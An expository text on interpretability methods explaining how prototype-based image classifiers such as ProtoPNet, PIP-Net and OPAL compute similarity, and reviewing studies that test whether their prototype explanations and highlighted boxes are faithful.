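TCAV needs activations, a gradient and one output number, so it also works on text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defines the same sensitivity and score for transformers, the networks used in most current language models. In a text classifier, the logit of a class takes the place of the zebra logit. A model that generates text has no such set of classes, so the analyst must choose an output to differentiate, such as the logit of a particular next word.

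*E-TCAV* includes a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia, with "insult", "obscene" and "neutral" as concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau computed scores for a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT and for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. Their fitted curve for one BERT layer gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.15 even with 300 random examples, so a single run could easily give 0.65 for a concept whose average score is 0.5.

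Models that grade speech produce a mark rather than a class, and for a candidate who suspects bias, only the effect on that mark matters. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* uses the gradient of the mark to test whether a speaker's first language or gender influences it or is only represented in the model.

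## How a prototype network computes and uses similarity

ProtoPNet, a network that Chen and colleagues designed to compare parts of images, calculates every class logit only from similarity scores, whereas a TCAV score plays no part in a model's predictions. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs that Schnoor and colleagues later used for α-TCAV.

### From a photograph to a logit

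ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. Two added layers set the number of channels to 128, 256 or 512 and keep every value between 0 and 1. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the output has 7 by 7 positions. The channel values at each position form a *patch vector*, which corresponds roughly to the part of the photograph around that position.

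A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each of the 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all. For each photograph, the network calculates the squared distance d² between every patch vector and every prototype, which makes 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 distances. It converts each one into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

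| d² | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 9.21 | 6.81 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The score is never negative, and only close matches raise it much. Reducing d² from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2, while reducing it from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6. The highest possible score depends on ε. If ε were 0.01, a perfect match would score 4.61 instead of 9.21.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A high score for a "head" prototype means that at least one patch vector is close to it, wherever that patch is in the photograph. The final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by learned weights and adds up the products for each class. It has no constant term, so each class's products sum exactly to its logit. These products resemble an additive attribution with a base value of zero, but they divide the logit among prototypes rather than parts of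 the photograph.

### The red-bellied woodpecker

Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker and show three of the species' prototypes. The last column of the table inverts the similarity formula, again with ε = 0.0001:

d² = (1 − εeˢ) / (eˢ − 1)

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 | 0.0014 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 | 0.0124 |
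| Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 | 0.0208 |

The wing's squared distance is about nine times the head's, yet its score is only a third lower. Both matches are close. If the vectors have 128 entries, a squared distance of 0.0014 means corresponding entries typically differ by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small distance does not establish that the two patches look alike to a person or that the displayed patch caused the score.

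The three contributions add up to 16.929, about half of the species' total of 32.736. The most similar prototype also contributes the most here, but only because the weights are nearly equal. A prototype with a similarity of 4.0 and a weight of 1.2 would contribute 4.8, more than the 4.5 from a prototype with a similarity of 4.5 and a weight of 1.0.

A prototype's contribution to one class also doesn't show what separates that class from another. For the same photograph, the red-cockaded woodpecker had a highest similarity of 2.452 and a total of 16.886 points, over half the red-bellied woodpecker's total. But softmax depends on the difference between logits, and a difference of 15.85 makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable. A prototype with the same weight for both species would raise both logits equally and not affect the choice between them.

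### Training in three stages

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. They keep the final weights fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where the classification error is the usual cross-entropy and the λ's set the relative importance of the other two terms. To get the cluster cost, one finds the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of its own class, then averages this over the training images. The separation cost uses the prototypes of all other classes and has a minus sign. For example, an image whose nearest own-class prototype is at 0.2 and whose nearest other prototype is at 0.5 adds 0.2 to the first average and −0.5 to the second. Training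 pulls the first pair together and pushes the second pair apart.

An image needs only one patch near one prototype to have a low cluster cost, and that patch doesn't have to show a bird. If one species always appears on water, a patch of water can lower the cost just as well as a beak. Chen and colleagues found background prototypes, and they remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes. This pruning removes a prototype of sky that occurs behind many species, but it would keep a prototype of water that occurs behind only one, which is more harmful because it is a spurious signal.

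The second stage is *projection*. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class, so each prototype corresponds to a specific part of a training photograph. ProtoPNet can therefore show that photograph. The earlier network by Li and colleagues needed a decoder to turn its prototypes into pictures, and the decoder failed to produce realistic ones for natural images. To choose which part of the photograph to show, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of scores to the photograph's size and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5 per cent of scores.

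Moving the prototypes during projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is 13.9 or more, depending on a constant δ between 0 and 1 that also limits the movement. For δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22 per cent of its distance from the image's nearest patch. If that distance is 0.04, the limit is below 0.01, so the condition is hardest to meet for the images that match a prototype best. The theorem also assumes weights of 0, not −0.5, between prototypes and other classes. The theorem explains why projection can be harmless, but it gives little assurance about a particular network. For that, one can measure the network's accuracy before and after projection.

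In the third stage, Chen and colleagues adjust only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not resemble species B". The weights between prototypes and their own classes can change too, which is why the woodpecker's are 1.180, 1.127 and 1.108. Training can repeat the three stages.

Building similarity into the calculation lowered accuracy on cropped bird photographs by up to 3.5 percentage points. With ResNet-152, ProtoPNet reached 78.0 per cent and the ordinary network 81.5. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet was slightly more accurate, at 76.1 per cent against 74.6. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but a complete explanation then has three times as many prototypes.

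### Trees, shared prototypes and channels

Later designs are meant to shorten the explanation by using fewer prototypes for each decision. On the bird data, according to Kumar (2025), ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and uses all of them for each decision, ProtoTree has 202 and uses about 8, and one version of PIP-Net has 495 and uses about 10.

ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Each node holds one prototype, and whether that prototype is present in the image determines the next branch. The explanation is a path through the tree, such as "red throat, yes; long beak, no". It relies on absent prototypes as much as present ones, whereas Chen and colleagues used their third stage to suppress negative reasoning.

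*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet with two designs that let classes share prototypes. The first, ProtoPool, keeps ProtoPNet's distance formula but subtracts the average score over all positions from the maximum. A prototype that scores 4 at one position and 1 on average gets 3, while one that scores 4 everywhere gets 0. This favours prototypes that match one small part of the image.

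PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so it has no distances to measure and nothing to project. It treats each channel of the last activation as a map of where one prototype occurs. A softmax across the channels makes the values at each position sum to 1, so that a patch belongs mostly to one prototype, and the network then takes each channel's maximum. During training, PIP-Net receives two altered versions of the same image patch, and one term of the loss is lower when it assigns both to the same prototype.

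Nauta (2023) designed *PIP-Net* to measure similarity more as people do, because earlier networks could learn a single prototype for both a dog and the sun. PIP-Net's final-layer weights cannot be negative, so finding a prototype can only add evidence for a class. Most of these weights are zero, which keeps the list of relevant prototypes short.

### Cosine similarity

Many recent networks replace the distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a squared distance of 5 but a cosine similarity of 1. Doubling all the activations in a layer therefore changes the distance but not the cosine similarity. If all vectors have length 1, the two measures rank matches identically, because d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

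*This Looks Better than That* (2024) compares the two measures on six convolutional networks and finds that cosine similarity tends to give higher accuracy on all six. It attributes much of the advantage of some later prototype networks to the switch to cosine similarity. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) uses the inner product instead, to widen the gap between strong and weak matches. Unlike cosine similarity, the inner product depends on vector length, so a patch vector with large values can score highly even if its direction differs somewhat from the prototype's.

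The choice of similarity measure also affects training. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), for example, adapts the cluster and separation costs to cosine similarity. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which covers heart recordings and sound, standardizes similarities before the final layer by subtracting each prototype's average similarity over the training set and dividing by the standard deviation. Contributions then measure departures from an average, much as SHAP values do. If a prototype's average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 becomes −1, which lowers the class's score if the weight is positive.

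### A learned codebook and fixed axes

In ProtoPNet, the prototypes and the space they lie in change together during training. Two designs from 2026 fix one of them in advance.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trained image network unchanged and learns a *codebook*, a list of about ten prototypes per class. It assigns each patch vector to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity and moves that prototype towards the vectors assigned to it. With the codebook fixed, it then trains a final layer with no negative weights.

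In ProtoQuant, a prototype's score depends on all the prototypes in the codebook. The network multiplies each cosine similarity by a constant α and applies softmax across the codebook. Suppose α is 10 and a patch has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to the only three prototypes. The scores are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Adding a near-copy of the first prototype, also with a similarity of 0.8, would lower the first prototype's score to 0.42, even though its similarity would still be 0.8. A low score can therefore mean either that the prototype matches the patch poorly or that it matches well but another prototype matches about as well.

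Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but projection would tie them to it more closely. The prototype that minimises their loss is the average of the patch vectors assigned to it, and that average may not appear in any single photograph.

In tests, small changes to the images reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent, and that of ProtoQuant with the ConvNeXt-Tiny network from 87.9 to 86.2 per cent. The two models use different underlying networks, so the codebook may not be the only reason ProtoQuant's accuracy fell less. The similarity scores changed less in TesNet, an older prototype network, than in this version of ProtoQuant.

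*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes and trains everything else. Each prototype is one axis of the output space, and each class is assigned five axes. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels at each position sum to 1, and the network takes each channel's maximum across positions. It then scales the vector of maxima to length 1. Each class has an *anchor*, a vector that points equally along that class's axes, and the class's logit is minus the distance between the scaled vector and the anchor.

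With two classes and two prototypes each, a scaled list of (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) lies 0.14 from the first class's anchor, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and 1.41 from the second's. If only one prototype responded, the list would be (1, 0, 0, 0), which lies 0.77 from the first anchor. The design therefore favours images that activate all of a class's prototypes. These prototypes have the same fixed weight, so the one with the highest score also contributes the most, which ProtoPNet does not guarantee.

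OPAL trains in one stage, without projection or cluster and separation losses. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, its accuracy on the birds was 85.6 per cent, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary network and 79.2 for ProtoPNet. But its logits are poor measures of confidence. With 200 classes, a perfect match has a logit of 0 and every other class has −1.41, so softmax gives the right class a probability of only 2 per cent.

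A prototype in OPAL is a channel, no longer a stored example. Carretero and colleagues illustrate each channel with patches that activate it strongly, so the explanation amounts to "this patch activates the same channel as those".

| Model | What a prototype is | Similarity score | How it enters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | A patch vector from a training image | Logarithm formula, highest over positions | Weighted sum |
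| ProtoPool | The same, shared between classes | Highest minus average | Weighted sum |
| ProtoTree | A learned part at a node of a tree | Presence or absence | Choice of branch |
| PIP-Net | A channel | Softmax across channels, highest over positions | Weighted sum, no negative weights |
| ProtoQuant | A vector in a codebook | Softmax of cosine similarities, highest over positions | Weighted sum, no negative weights |
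| OPAL | A fixed axis | Softmax across channels, highest over positions | Distance to a class anchor |

### Whether the listed prototypes justify the decision

A person cannot read 2,000 contributions, so a typical ProtoPNet explanation lists the few prototypes with the highest scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a list may be compatible with a different prediction. Its example is a five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor from royal penguins.

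| Prototype | Score | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A one-prototype explanation is "royal beak, with a score of 8", which implies that no other prototype scored higher. But an image that scores 6 for emperor beak and 7 for neck patch, with the other scores unchanged, also fits this explanation. Its logits are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network would classify it as an emperor penguin.

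Soria and colleagues define an *abductive latent explanation* as a set of conditions on the network's intermediate values that is *sufficient* for the prediction, meaning that every input that meets the conditions gets the same predicted class.

The simpler algorithm adds prototypes in order of score until the explanation is sufficient. At each step, it fixes the scores of the listed prototypes and lets every other score vary between 0 and the lowest listed score. It then constructs the worst case for each rival class by giving the highest allowed score to every unlisted prototype with a higher weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and 0 to the rest. The algorithm stops if the predicted class still beats every rival.

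If the explanation for the penguin lists only the royal beak, the other scores could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor beak, neck patch and black back all score 8 and the crests score 0, so emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining scores to 3. Royal now wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so the explanation is sufficient. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs on the list because its low score rules out stronger evidence for an emperor penguin.

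Similarly, the three prototypes in the woodpecker example add 16.9 points to the red-bellied species' score, but any other prototype could still have a similarity of up to 3.89. Ten red-cockaded prototypes with that similarity and weights of about 1.07 would add about 42 points to that species' score.

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven data sets. The table gives the average number of prototypes the algorithm had to list for five of those data sets.

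| Data set | Prototypes in the model | Listed, correct predictions | Listed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | No wrong predictions in the sample |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

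Wrong predictions need longer lists, probably because the winning class tends to lead by less, so the algorithm must fix more scores to guarantee that no other class can score higher. Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty.

A second algorithm uses the distances between prototypes, which are known once training ends. If a patch vector is 0.1 from prototype A, and A is 1 from prototype B, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from B. Its similarity to B is then between 0.60 and 0.80, and the explanation doesn't need to include B. The algorithm adds pairs of a position and a prototype until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that aren't needed. On the birds, this left an average of 671 of the 98,000 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

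Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading for the models they trained, but their averages don't establish this for every data set. Correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average, yet most of them could still need fewer than ten. For birds, the average is so far above ten that ten prototypes are probably too few for most photographs.

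The combinations of scores that overturn a prediction in the worst case may also never occur in a real photograph. The algorithm lets the unlisted scores vary independently, but two prototypes of similar heads will tend to score high or low together. The same objection applies to interventional Shapley values, because computing them involves running the model on inputs that cannot occur. A list that passes the test is sufficient, but a shorter one might be sufficient for all real photographs.

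A list of ten prototypes can accurately report the largest scores, but in a ProtoPNet trained on birds, ten are usually too few to guarantee the prediction. ProtoTree avoids much of this problem if each image follows a single path, because any image that takes the same branches reaches the same prediction. The eight or so prototypes on that path are then enough to guarantee the prediction, provided that they include the ones the image lacked.

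## Whether a high prototype similarity means what it appears to mean

Even a list of prototypes long enough to guarantee a prediction helps only a reader who knows what each similarity score means. ProtoPNet usually shows a patch of the new photograph beside a patch of a training photograph, with their similarity score. Someone who sees two bird heads and a score of 6.5 will probably conclude that the heads look alike, that the head in the new photograph produced the score, and that this prototype responds to heads in other photographs too. The formula guarantees none of this, because it uses only the distance between two vectors.

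Any of these conclusions can be wrong while the others are right. A prototype might respond only to heads, but do so because of a colour the reader hasn't noticed. Or the two heads might match for reasons a birdwatcher would accept, while the display draws its box around a branch.

### Patches that look alike and patches that score alike

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if two patches that look similar to a person get a high similarity score and two that look different do not. They tested both conditions on the CUB bird photographs.

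One experiment tested whether a prototype could get a high similarity score for a patch that looks nothing like it. It started from a correctly classified photograph with a sensible match, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. The next step was to search for faint noise that would raise the prototype's similarity to another place, such as the stomach, and lower its similarity to the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. After 40 small steps along the gradient, the prototype matched the stomach better than the head, and the network still classified the species correctly.

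To find out how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and attacked the five most similar prototypes in each. The noise moved at least one of the five to a different place in 99.5 per cent of the photographs for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, and in 93 per cent for one based on ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, reduced these figures to 34 and 27 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

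Noise of this kind requires an attacker who can compute the network's gradients. The other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. It uses JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding detail and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, out of 200, to a quality of 20 per cent, as if those photographs had come from a different source. After training, they gave the network compressed test photographs of these species, noted which prototype scored highest, and then gave it the uncompressed versions, which a person can hardly tell from the compressed ones. In the examples they show, that prototype's score dropped sharply and other prototypes took the top places.

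They also measured accuracy on two test sets, one with the same 100 species compressed as in training and one with no compression. The last two columns show the results after their proposed remedy, which is to compress each training photograph with a probability of one half, regardless of species.

| Underlying network | Half the species compressed | No compression | After remedy: half compressed | After remedy: no compression |
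|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

About half of the photographs are identical in the two test sets, so the drop of 31 to 36 points in the first two columns comes entirely from the other half. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by about 63 to 72 points for the species with compressed training photographs. A network that detects the compression artefacts can also rule out half of the species, which probably explains why ResNet-18 reached 80.2 per cent here but only 75.8 per cent when Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on ordinary photographs.

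The artefacts are a spurious signal that is harder to find than a watermark in one corner, because they cover the whole photograph, including the bird. Even a perfectly placed box around the head would therefore lead people to attribute the high similarity to the head's appearance.

The remedy works because compression no longer predicts the species. It made the similarity scores steadier, though Hoffmann and colleagues say it did not fully solve the problem. It also works only if someone already knows about the artefact. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as speckle in ultrasound images, have the same effect. Fewer people would notice a strange match between two scans than between two birds.

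### Which properties of a patch raise the score

A match can be ambiguous even without a spurious signal. If a prototype shows the head of a white pelican, the score might depend on the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which properties mattered by changing one visual property of the photograph at a time. They shifted its hue, reduced its saturation or contrast, distorted shapes by moving pixels along a wave, or smoothed away fine texture. A property's importance is the similarity score before the change minus the score after it, measured at the same position. If shifting the hue lowers the score from 4.6 to 2.4, hue has an importance of 2.2 for that match.

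A general description of a prototype averages the importance over all training photographs, weighting each by its original similarity. Otherwise, the many photographs that don't contain the prototype would pull the average towards zero. For example, if hue has an importance of 2 in a photograph with a similarity of 5, and an importance of 0 in one with a similarity of 0.5, the weighted average is 1.8 instead of 1.

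Among the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the importance of hue, texture and shape varied widely, while saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. Some prototypes were misleading. One showed a webbed foot, but its score depended mainly on hue, and the closest matches from another species had red feet. Another showed a red eye, but its score depended little on hue, and the closest matches from other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird scored highly against a bird of a different colour because both had a dotted texture.

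These importance scores depend on how strongly one alters each property. Nauta and colleagues tuned the five changes so that each moved the activations by the same average distance. This makes the scores comparable in terms of the changes' effect on the network, but the changes may not look equally strong to a person. The properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can blur an outline. A prototype that depends on compression artefacts might get a high score for texture, which would also be misleading.

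Nauta and colleagues also claim that the averages hold beyond the training photographs, reporting that a t-test found no significant difference between training and test images. But the p-values they quote are far below 0.05, which would normally mean the test did find one. With 2,000 prototypes, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the averages may still be close.

### Where the highlighted box comes from

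ProtoPNet places the box by enlarging its 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. ProtoTree does the same, but first sets every cell except the highest to zero. Both methods assume that a cell describes the 32 by 32 pixels at the corresponding place in the photograph.

A cell depends on many more pixels than that. In a network with 3 by 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A value in the second layer combines 3 by 3 of those values, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a value in the third layer depends on 7 by 7. Each time a layer halves the grid, this square grows twice as fast in the layers that follow. The pixels that can affect a value are its *receptive field*. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the receptive field in the last layers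 may be the entire photograph. ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

Pixels in the receptive field don't all matter equally, so the box could still be roughly right. To test this, Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the most strongly highlighted pixels, in steps of up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If the highlighted pixels had produced the score, little should remain. They compared the enlarged map with *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), which takes the highest similarity score and divides it among the values that produced it, working back layer by layer to the pixels. The table gives the average similarity remaining for patches of test photographs, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

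| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 71% | 97% |

For ProtoTree, blackening the region shown in the standard display had hardly more effect than blackening random pixels. PRP did better in all four cases. A third method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, ranked between PRP and the enlarged map.

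A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. 52 per cent of ProtoTree's test patches were background according to the standard enlarged map, but only 0.5 per cent were according to PRP. Someone relying on the enlarged map would have suspected that the model recognised birds by their surroundings, such as branches. For ProtoPNet, PRP reduced the share of background patches by less, from 23 to 17 per cent with VGG-19 and from 9 to 8 per cent with ResNet-50. Its photographs were cropped to the bird, which left less background for a misplaced box to land on. The remaining 17 per cent with VGG-19 suggests that some of ProtoPNet's matches do depend on the background.

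The imprecise display can also cause the opposite error, hiding a network's reliance on an irrelevant artefact. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which this happened.

Xu-Darme and colleagues used PRP to choose pixels in the prototypes' own training photographs and blackened progressively more of them. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2 per cent of the image was blackened. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19 and for ProtoTree, this took about 7 per cent. A small part of the photograph therefore seems to have most of the influence, even though the receptive field may cover all of it. However, the black marks themselves may account for some of the drop, since blackening random pixels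 reduced the average similarity for the ResNet-50 bird prototypes to 77 per cent.

PRP improves the display but does not change the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that such networks are not yet inherently self-explaining, because the features a network uses can lie on the bird and still be ones that nobody understands.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

One can also leave the box alone and change everything around it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the term *spatial explanation misalignment* for cases where a prototype's activation depends on parts of the image outside the highlighted region. Their benchmark measures how much a prototype's location, activation and rank change when someone alters the image:

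- The location change is 1 minus the area that the old and new boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If a box 50 pixels square moves 25 pixels sideways, the boxes share 1,250 pixels out of 3,750, so the change is 0.67.
- The activation change is the change in the similarity score divided by the original score. A fall from 4 to 3 gives 0.25.
- The rank change is the number of places the prototype moves when all prototypes are listed in order of their scores. A move from first to sixth place gives 5.

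A prototype's rank matters because the display usually shows only the top few. If many prototypes have similar scores, one can drop out of the explanation even though its score has hardly changed.

Schlinge and colleagues used the first two measures to test PRP on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They added faint random noise to every pixel outside the box. If the box contained everything relevant, it would stay in place and its score would not change. PIP-Net came closest to this result. ProtoPNet came second, but the position of its best match shifted more, which they take to mean that its prototypes depend on wider regions than PRP shows. The boxes were less reliable for ProtoPool. Faint noise is a mild test, and a score that stays the same under it might still change if the background were replaced.

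A separate test slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole photograph and added noise, blur and light JPEG compression. PIP-Net's matches again moved and changed the least, probably because it trains on altered versions of each patch. This training makes the scores robust to the alterations it uses, but other alterations may still affect them. The ranks of PIP-Net's prototypes changed more than their scores because the five best prototypes often had nearly equal scores.

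Sacha and colleagues also propose a method that compensates for misalignment and apply it to existing models. Like better displays, the method addresses where the evidence comes from, but it does not establish whether a person would find the two patches similar.

### Whether a prototype stands for one part

The CUB bird photographs come with marked positions for parts such as the beak and wings. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* uses these marks to determine which part a prototype responds to in each photograph, and computes two scores from the results. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) defines *consistency* as the percentage of prototypes that respond to the same part in different photographs, and *stability* as the percentage that respond to the same part after noise is added to a photograph. If a prototype had to respond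 to the same part in at least 80 per cent of photographs to count as consistent, one that responded to the beak in nine out of ten would qualify, and one that alternated between the beak and the wing would not.

Consistency and stability scores can differ greatly. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) found that only 2.5 per cent of the prototypes in a transformer-based version of ProtoPNet kept to one part from bird to bird (consistency), while 54.6 per cent stayed on the same part when noise was the only change (stability). Someone who tested a prototype by adding noise to a single photograph could easily think it was better defined than it is.

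Schlinge and colleagues used their own version of consistency, based on how often each marked part falls inside a prototype's box across the test set. Consistency was low for all three of their models, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. The boxes covered about a tenth of the bird on average. The researchers could often guess what a prototype represented from one photograph, but the guess failed when they looked at the matching training patch.

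For PIP-Net, the score was much lower than a similar measure in the original PIP-Net study, which used only the ten training images closest to each prototype. These images naturally resemble one another, and they are also the ones a display is most likely to show. A prototype can therefore look like a clear concept in its best matches and still respond to several parts in ordinary photographs.

Pruning, which Chen and colleagues designed to remove background prototypes, did little to help ProtoPNet. It deleted about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the remaining boxes overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, within the variation between runs. These comparisons may understate what the three designs can do, because Schlinge and colleagues trained them under uniform conditions and reached accuracies 5 to 10 per cent below the published ones.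 PIP-Net also had a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the annotations, which mark each part with a single point that a box can miss even when it covers most of a wing. *Tell me why* (2025) therefore adapted both scores, consistency and stability, to FunnyBirds, a synthetic data set with precise part annotations. But better annotations can't correct a misplaced box, because both scores measure where the display places the box. They also don't measure why a prototype responds there, so a prototype that always lands on the head would be perfectly consistent even if it were detecting compression artefacts.

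Several prototypes may also stand for the same part. Nauta and colleagues found 63 identical pairs and another 93 nearly identical pairs among the 9,000 same-species pairs of prototypes in their ProtoPNet. Projection can cause this by replacing two prototypes with the same training patch. A list of ten prototypes may therefore contain fewer than ten separate reasons.

According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to gather on the single region that best separates the classes. Many designs penalise prototypes that are too alike, but the pressure to classify correctly overpowers the penalty. The paper instead proposes a fixed constraint based on Stiefel geometry, which deals with sets of unit-length vectors all at right angles to one another. This constraint rules out duplicate vectors, but it does not by itself ensure that the prototypes stand for different parts,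 because a beak's colour and shape could correspond to perpendicular directions at the same place in the photograph.

### Encoding each part alone

Wide receptive fields are an even greater problem in transformers, which many image classifiers now use. A transformer divides the photograph into patches, and self-attention mixes information from all the patches into each patch's vector. After a few layers, the vector at the beak's position may also carry information about the wings. Tomczyk and colleagues call this *leakage*. To measure how much existing models depend on it, they passed each highlighted region through the network with all other patches removed, first without retraining and then after retraining the last layers.

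A separate removal test replaced each region with the average colour and measured how much of the evidence credited to that region remained. The table gives results on the bird photographs for four earlier models, including one by Zhu and colleagues, and for IsoPartFormer, a new model designed to prevent leakage.

| Model | Accuracy with leakage | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Evidence left after removal | Consistency |
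|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 2.5% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 30.0% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 49.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 63.0% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | n/a | 91.9% | 5.9% | 67.8% |

The immediate drop in accuracy overstates how much the networks depend on leakage, because they were never trained on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points and regained 29 after retraining. ProtoPNet lost 40 and regained only 12, so much of its accuracy probably did depend on information from outside the displayed regions.

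The model by Zhu and colleagues had the highest consistency of the earlier designs, but 86 per cent of the evidence credited to a part remained after that part was removed. A display can therefore reliably highlight the same part even though most of the score does not depend on it.

Tomczyk and colleagues attribute the remaining evidence to leakage from the rest of the image, but some of it could come from the prototype's similarity to whatever replaces the removed part. If a prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a beak and 0.75 with a plain grey square, replacing the beak with the square leaves 83 per cent of the score even without leakage. ProtoViT's results are consistent with this, since removing all the other regions instead changed the evidence for a part by only 10 per cent. The comparison within Tomczyk and colleagues' own design is more convincing evidence of leakage, because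 the same model kept 86 per cent of the evidence with full attention and 6 per cent without leakage.

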